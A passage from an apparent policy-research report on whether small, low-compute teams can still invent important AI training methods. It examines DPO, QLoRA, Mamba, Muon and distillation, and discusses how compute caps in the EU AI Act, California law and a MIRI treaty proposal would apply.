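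Companies now make nearly all notable models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42. The report covers notable models of every size, so its numbers do not continue Besiroglu and colleagues' series. The count of one university model is probably too low, though even ten would have left universities far behind. The data date from February 2026, and models can qualify through citations, which take time to accumulate.

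The reports that describe leading models have also acquired very long author lists:

| Report | Names listed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 31 |
| LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) | 14 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | About 280 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | More than 3,000 |

Some of this growth comes from crediting contributors more generously, and a much smaller group may have made the main decisions. LLaMA is an exception. Its 14 authors trained the largest version on 2,048 A100 GPUs, using about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3 used. In early 2023, a small team could still produce a leading open-weight model if their employer provided the computing cluster.

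### The price of keeping up

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. A group with a fixed budget therefore falls behind the frontier in compute by a factor of about 3.4 every year, or more than 400 in five years.

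GPT-NeoX-20B used about 3% as much compute as the largest training run of the two years before it. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 3% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵. A run of that size would cost about $28 million on Nvidia H100s, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and 30% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. GPT-NeoX-20B's final run cost $350,000. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the machine time for it in exchange for publicity, but few sponsors would do the same for a $28 million run.

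Estimates of how fast the cost of frontier training runs is rising differ. Epoch AI now says it rises 3.5-fold a year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found a two- to threefold annual rise over eight years and projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's model database and finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have cost about 60 times as much. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs.

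Company spending is easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. These sums also pay for experiments and serving customers.

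### Methods from small groups since 2022

Inventing a method, by contrast, can require only a small experiment, as it did for GANs and the Transformer. Five inventions are the strongest candidates.

**Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).** Developers turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant partly by training it on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method first trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It then adjusted the language model by trial and error to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its original behaviour. Six researchers at Stanford showed in 2023 that the reward model was unnecessary. In theory, the best model under the old method gives an answer the probability

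new = old × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all answers to a question sum to 1. Rearranging gives

reward = β log(new / old) + β log Z

Z is the same for both answers in a pair, so it disappears when one subtracts their rewards. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and training only has to reduce

loss = −log σ(β log(new/old) for the chosen answer − β log(new/old) for the rejected one)

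The function σ turns any number into a probability. At the start, new equals old, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The difference is 0.1 × (log 4 + log 2) ≈ 0.21, which σ turns into 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.59.

The Stanford group tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, including EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia. According to the notes published with its code, training a 2.8-billion-parameter model took under three hours on four A100s.

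Fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters normally takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the training program stores several numbers for every weight. Tim Dettmers and three colleagues at the University of Washington developed QLoRA, a way to do it on one 48-gigabyte GPU. Their program stores the original weights at 4 bits each, about 33 gigabytes in all, and leaves them unchanged. It learns only small additions to them, using a technique called LoRA that Microsoft researchers had introduced in 2021. For a table of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, which has 67 million entries, the program learns two thin tables, 8,192 × 64 and 64 × 8,192, which together have about 1 million entries and multiply to give an addition of the right shape. The largest model, built on Meta's LLaMA, took 24 hours to fine-tune on one GPU.

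**Mamba.** The cost of attention grows with the square of a text's length. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton returned to a running summary, h, which the network updates at each token x:

new h = a × old h + b × x

Mamba updates its state at each token by multiplying the old state by a and adding the current input multiplied by b, so an a closer to 1 preserves more of the old state. Earlier designs of this type used the same a and b for every token, while Mamba computes them from the current token. Mamba also doesn't have to process tokens one at a time during training, which is the main fault of recurrent networks. Two successive updates can be combined into one of the same form, so a program can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. Gu and Dao trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens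 of the Pile. The largest took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have cost around $30,000 at $2 per A100-hour.

Keller Jordan developed Muon in 2024 with help from several others. It is an optimizer, the rule that converts the results of the backward pass into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, handles each weight separately, while Muon handles a layer's weights as one table. A few patterns of change tend to dominate the update to such a table. Muon gives every pattern the same strength, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become 1.

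Jordan tested Muon in a public contest to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s, and it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A run of that length costs about $7, so Jordan, like Goodfellow in 2014, could test the idea for almost no money.

In a single-author 2025 paper from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and passes them repeatedly through the same two layers to improve the draft. Training took about three days on four H100 GPUs. The network solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Several large language models of the time did worse. Unlike those models, the network cannot write text, and it can solve only the kind of puzzle it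 was trained on.

| Method | Authors | Institution | Documented use by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (2023) | 6 | Stanford | Meta's Llama 3, many other open-weight models |
| QLoRA (2023) | 4 | University of Washington | Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning tools |
| Mamba (2023) | 2 | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton | Combined with attention in models from AI21, Nvidia and IBM |
| Muon (2024) | 7, led by Jordan | None behind the project as a whole | Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 |
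| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 1 | Samsung | Mostly follow-up research |

The standard for the older cases was adoption by much of the field. DPO and QLoRA meet it, and Muon probably does too. Moonshot, a Chinese company, found that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mamba is a partial success, since most models that use it also have some attention layers. It is too early to include the Tiny Recursive Model.

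Muon also comes closer than any of the older cases to being small in all four senses. Its developers worked largely in public and online, though some belonged to universities, and one had co-founded a company that rents out GPUs. Jordan announced the method in a blog post. He later joined OpenAI, as did Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper.

Five landmark cases in a decade is one every two years, so about two would be expected in the four years since 2022. DPO, QLoRA and Muon are enough to meet that. Even if none of them qualified, four years without a case would occur by chance about 13% of the time at the old rate. The count therefore gives no good reason to think such methods have become rarer.

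AlexNet, GANs and the Transformer each gave thousands of researchers something new to work on, whereas later advances such as DPO, QLoRA and Muon simplify an existing step or reduce the computing resources it needs. OpenAI introduced the largest change of direction since 2022, the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites reasoning models, Transformer-based language models and scaling laws as evidence that the organisations with the most compute produce many of the most notable innovations, but concedes that the inventors may not have needed all that compute.

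That evidence is more about rich employers than team size. Ten people wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, and small groups inside large companies may still be doing the decisive work.

### Late and missing evidence

Recognition is slow, so recent years seem to have produced fewer landmarks than they did, from large teams as well as small ones. ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rejected the Mamba paper for its 2024 meeting, when other researchers were already building on it. A method from 2025 that almost nobody uses today may look like a landmark in 2030.

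Secrecy hides company work more than university work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, and they estimated from a statistical model that all-industry teams did so about 49% of the time. Disclosure has since become much rarer. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, compared with about half in 2020. OpenAI has never published a full account of how it trained its first reasoning model, o1. This report identifies landmark methods by how they spread, and a method that a company keeps secret cannot spread that way. The public record therefore now overstates universities' share of new methods and omits small teams whose breakthroughs were kept secret by their companies.

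Because the field has grown, whether such episodes have become rarer depends on whether they are counted per year or per paper. NeurIPS accepted about 370 papers in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and more than 5,000 in 2025. If small teams still produce as many landmark methods each year as they used to, the chance that any given paper is one of them has fallen by more than 90%. The yearly count helps in judging whether the next important method could come from an obscure group, but the odds per paper are a better guide for a student deciding whether to attempt one.

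### Copying the leaders

EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 stopped at 18% of the original's training compute. Epoch AI has examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up today, using the examples of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Both are far richer than any small team, so if they can't keep up, a university group has no chance of matching a whole frontier model.

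A company with fewer resources might invent better methods because it has more reason to gamble on unusual ideas, which cost less to try when training runs are small. But the leading companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect the poorer companies to innovate faster.

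Small teams might also copy methods, even unpublished ones. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, but only outlined its design. A University of Washington group led by David Baker built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the day DeepMind's full paper appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Baker's group reached this accuracy in seven months, using 64 V100 GPUs. Epoch AI calls the group a small team, although the paper has more than 30 authors, many of whom contributed laboratory work on particular proteins.

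Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half of AlphaFold 2's total. The estimate appears to use the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed of 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits peak at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the group used those circuits at the same fraction of peak, the total would be 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's. So RoseTTAFold shows that outsiders could work out most of the method quickly, but not that they could do it with less compute.

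Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its very rough figure for o1. Knowing that something is possible makes others willing to spend money on it, and that knowledge seems to have helped a great deal here. But the leaders can copy too, since they read their rivals' papers. Developers that copy also still bear much of the cost. Using documents that MiniMax and Zhipu AI filed before their stock-market listings, Epoch AI found that both still used more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

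The remaining approach is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek produced about 800,000 worked examples with R1, some 4 billion tokens, and used them to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The results depended heavily on size:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
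| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, and by far more for a single narrow skill. It doubts that all three approaches together would close a tenfold gap. It acknowledges that the evidence is thin. A leader can also always stop selling access to its best model.

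Small teams have done best with narrow skills. In early 2025 ten researchers, most of them at Stanford or the University of Washington, released s1. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 of machine time. s1 scored 57% on AIME, against 45% for o1-preview, but 60% on GPQA, where o1-preview scored 73%. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, was a co-author.

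The $14 excludes almost everything that made s1 possible. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the Qwen model, several hundred thousand times as much as the fine-tuning took. Recent university work usually builds on models trained by others. DPO relied on EleutherAI's weights and QLoRA on Meta's, just as dozens of academic groups had built on Google's BERT a few years earlier. Small teams now depend on open weights as EleutherAI depended on borrowed hardware, and a company can end that access by keeping its next model closed.

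### Renting a frontier model

A small team can also pay to use a model without having access to its weights. On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, settled a computer science question that had been open for decades.

The problem is to connect a set of points at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each possible link. A simple method sorts the links by cost and accepts each one that does not close a loop. Sorting a million links takes about 20 comparisons per link, and this number rises as the network grows. Researchers had already replaced it with a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. They also had a method whose work per link does not grow, but it relied on random choices. The new algorithm achieves the same without randomness. Its value is theoretical,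 because the old methods were fast enough in practice.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge open problem and says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. He quotes the three authors, who say that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

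Counting only the three authors, this is a very small team with no hardware of its own. But they hardly qualify if a small team means the people who did the decisive work, because the decisive ideas came from a model that took OpenAI's staff and computers to build. The authors did contribute the expertise needed to recognise a correct proof and put it into a form that others could follow.

*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, 2026) is a second example from the same day. Dmitry Rybin, working alone, gave the model unsolved problems from public collections. Each problem is to find the best possible schedule, route or design and prove that no better one exists. A single copy of the model, running for half an hour on average, solved or improved on many of them. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results with 300 copies of its own model.

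Neither example is a new machine-learning method. Rybin did include one neural network, for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, but it reached only 70% accuracy against a normal 85%. That was hardly a fair test, because he had asked for mathematical bounds on the network's error and the model used neither a GPU nor the standard training methods. A rented model can propose ideas for machine learning as well as for mathematics, but someone still has to train networks to find out which ideas work, and the amount of compute needed for that is a separate question.

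Renting models also gives small teams less of an advantage than borrowed hardware once did, because the models' owners can use them on the same problems. On the day Khanna, Putterman and Song posted their paper, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The owners' advantage should be larger in machine learning, since they have the chips to run many more copies of the model and test the resulting ideas. Outsiders have started to pool their resources. The mathematician Pace Nielsen, a reader of Aaronson's post, pointed to a website where people donate money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

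## How much computing power new algorithms need, and what limits on it would stop

Researchers usually have to train networks to find out whether a new method works, so government limits on compute might also slow the invention of methods. Barnett tested this by estimating the compute needed to develop 36 methods used in two leading open-weight models. About half would have fitted within a very tight limit. Other researchers have found that a few methods account for most of the measured progress, and that these help mainly in large training runs.

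### Thirty-six methods and what they cost to develop

Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed each model's pretraining methods, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the estimated training compute of every model in the paper. He also recorded the hardware's capacity where the paper gave it. The table shows some of his estimates, with capacity converted to Nvidia H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

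| Method | Purpose | Total compute | Hardware, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's training data structures among many GPUs | Negligible | 50 |
| Rotary embeddings (2021) | Mark word order | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against training text | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |
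| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Uses only part of the network for each token | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Predicts several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, such as dividing a model among many GPUs. Because they don't change the result of training, their inventors only had to run a few training steps instead of training a model to the end, though some needed hundreds of GPUs for those steps.

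Among the other 27, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Barnett estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled each year. Compute per paper still grew more slowly than the training compute of frontier models, which has risen about fivefold a year since 2020.

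Barnett classifies seven of the 36 methods as academic. Six of these seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP, under half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

### What a cap would have stopped

A regulator could limit compute in two ways. A FLOP cap would give each researcher or company a budget of operations, such as 10²¹ a month, which cloud companies or meters built into the chips could enforce. A hardware cap would limit the chips anyone could own or use. Barnett calculated how many of the 36 methods caps of different sizes would have excluded, and found that a FLOP cap at GPT-2's training compute would have excluded only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow the invention of methods dramatically, and that US export controls on AI chips were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

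His table supports the first result. If GPT-2 took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, as estimated earlier, 21 of the 36 methods fall below the cap, including the nine that used almost no computing power.

The hardware result is less certain because the table gives hardware for only 23 methods. Thirteen of those fit within eight H100s, and one more is right at that limit. But the methods with no hardware listed include some of the most demanding. Six of them used more than 10²³ FLOP each, which would take eight H100s at least a year at 40% of their peak speed. The true share of methods that would have fitted is probably a little under half.

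Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts could have used far more compute. If every project took ten times the compute reported in its paper, the number that fit under the GPT-2 cap would drop from 21 to 15 (42% of all the projects), so the result is fairly robust to this problem. He also left out the earlier research each method built on and later studies that tested whether the method still worked in larger models.

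A bigger gap in Barnett's list is the many methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish, which may have taken more compute to develop than the ones he included. He also excluded training after pretraining, so the list omits DPO and the methods behind reasoning models.

Estimates based on the computing power used in past research overstate what a cap would stop, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of methods.

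Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median new method, again excluding methods that need almost no compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour and 30% of peak speed, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million. A start-up with investors could pay that, but most university groups could not. A cap at that level would begin to slow the invention of methods and would still be 10 to 100 times below the resources used for frontier models in 2025.

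That projection may be too high for the good ideas that need the least computing power. Keller Jordan's $7 tests of the Muon optimizer, for example, used eight H100s, the same number as in Barnett's cap. Muon is not in the catalogue because neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 used it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives every method equal weight, so a small change to rotary embeddings counts as much as the Transformer. To compare the value of methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method reaches a given accuracy with 10¹⁸ FLOP and the old one needs 5 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 5. The gain is about the same in small and large training runs for some methods, but it grows with compute for others, which are called scale-dependent innovations.

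Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such innovations by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The full modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the most common kind of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with allowances for better data and other methods that the team didn't test, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

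They then compared how quickly the two designs improved with more compute. Because text is partly unpredictable, every language model has some minimum error. After subtracting it, the team found that the remaining error shrank in proportion to 1/C^0.093 for the Transformer and 1/C^0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the training compute.

The small difference between these exponents accumulates as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the Transformer's remaining error by 19%, because 1/10^0.093 ≈ 0.81. For the same cut, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24 times as much. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. On the curves the team fitted to its experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

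The second scale-dependent change was in how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla project found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla split brings no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² and about a 7-fold gain at 10²³.

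The team combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Since the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. The first two factors account for 88% of the total (log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,400)). If this is right, most of the measured progress came from two changes whose value increased as companies spent more on compute. A group that kept its training runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from better methods over the decade, less than the 32-fold that the team attributes to better hardware.

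The experiments were very small, however. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, half as many as AlexNet. At 40 tokens per parameter, training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 result extends the curves about 65,000-fold beyond the data. Small errors in the slope therefore matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning large Transformers.

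An Epoch AI newsletter article on an earlier version of the study called the extrapolation heroic and suggested that better training data might explain much of the progress instead. Models had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little, which scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose writer admits to having no experience training language models, roughly breaks down why Andrej Karpathy's $73 copy of GPT-2 cost about 600 times less than the original. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to more efficient software and 8 to better data. These are guesses, but the data factor matters for small teams because Karpathy used a collection that anyone can download.

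### Whether small tests can find large gains

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided methods into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones. From published results, they estimated the gains from two compute-dependent methods as 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, such as DeepSeekMoE, which use only part of the network for each token. The compute-independent methods had gains below 2.

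They also tested several methods on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
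| Layer normalisation (keeps each layer's numbers in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A laboratory that tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would probably have dropped it. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the results are odd. The gain from the three supposedly compute-independent methods fell by nearly half in the larger model. Sparse attention also reached a lower error than the standard design in the larger model, which should have given it a gain above 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

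Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, has objected that researchers can find a scale-dependent method without a frontier training run, by testing it at several small sizes and extrapolating. He also pointed out that the invention of methods had not slowed as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, reports and answers this objection in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Josephson accepts that extrapolation can work but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

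The history of language models supports both of them. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's steeper slope with three days of final experiments on eight V100 GPUs, the kind of test Davidson has in mind. But they already knew what to look for, and their estimate of the gain at full scale was very uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated their recommendation from smaller models, and it was wrong partly because those models were too small. The Epoch AI article quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

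Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible because inventing a method can take little compute even when proving and using its full value takes a lot. The Transformer's inventors could recognise a good design on one machine, but OpenAI later used about 7,800 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as they had used for all their experiments. Testing Muon took little compute, but most developers had reason to trust it only after Moonshot had used a modified version to train Kimi K2.

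The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, could not have been found at 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepMind had to train many fairly large models, using about a third of GPT-3's compute in total. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the invention of the Transformer but blocked the Chinchilla experiments. It would also have prevented anyone from getting the Transformer's largest gains, a loss that Barnett's count does not measure.

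### The five cases and legal thresholds

Existing laws use compute thresholds to identify powerful models, not to control research. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

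The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the rules can cover even models that nobody outside the developer's company uses.

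California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about these models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

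The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which persuaded Connor Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, wants far lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

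The table applies the proposed training limits to the runs described earlier. Only Grok 4 exceeds California's threshold.

| Training run | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold | Treatment under MIRI's training limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN, first test (2014) | At most 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3 billion times smaller | Unrestricted |
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 21 million times smaller | Unrestricted |
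| Transformer (2017) | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 million times smaller | Unrestricted |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 120,000 times smaller | Unrestricted |
| GPT-J (2021) | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 670 times smaller | Approval and monitoring |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 200 times smaller | Approval and monitoring |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | 175 times smaller | Approval and monitoring |
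| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 times smaller | Prohibited |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50 times larger | Prohibited |

All five cases used far less computing power than the EU and California thresholds. This is not a flaw in the laws, which are meant to manage the risks of finished models, and AlexNet posed no risk of catastrophe. But regulators would get no warning of the next advance like the Transformer from either law. MIRI's limits would have covered the projects that ran on borrowed hardware (EleutherAI's two largest models and Stable Diffusion), but not the experiments that introduced new designs.

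### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

MIRI aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues believe building it with present methods could lead to human extinction. They argue that the limits on training would fail if research continued, because better methods would allow more capable models within the same limits.

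The most demanding of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would not have stopped any of them. Twenty-four took less than 10²² FLOP and would not have needed approval either.

One of the three reasons Scher and colleagues give for restricting research is that efficiency steadily improves, by their estimate threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in just over four years. The treaty would also require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. To provide the same protection, that limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt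 is practical and consider wrong in principle.

They also worry that a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency could undermine the treaty with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Their remaining concern is that somebody might find an approach to AI other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

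Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the argument from steady progress. If much of the threefold annual improvement came from using the Transformer in ever larger runs, it would slow once a treaty stopped the runs from growing. The 2026 forum post estimates that the core learning methods have improved by about 30% a year since the Transformer. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take almost 18 years instead of four. The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of tenfold a year when better data and later stages of training are included, which would shorten the time to two years. Nobody has measured progress under a strict cap, so the treaty's designers can't know how soon its limits would become too loose.

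The argument from sudden jumps is stronger. All the experiments in the Transformer paper together used 1/250 of the compute at which MIRI would require approval for a single training run. Any limit on training strict enough to prevent the Transformer's invention would also have blocked ordinary university research.

The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips or ways of making them. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would penalise violations. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Informants would receive protection. The closest precedents concern nuclear weapons.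 A 1946 US law makes certain information about them secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government.

### Objections to restricting research

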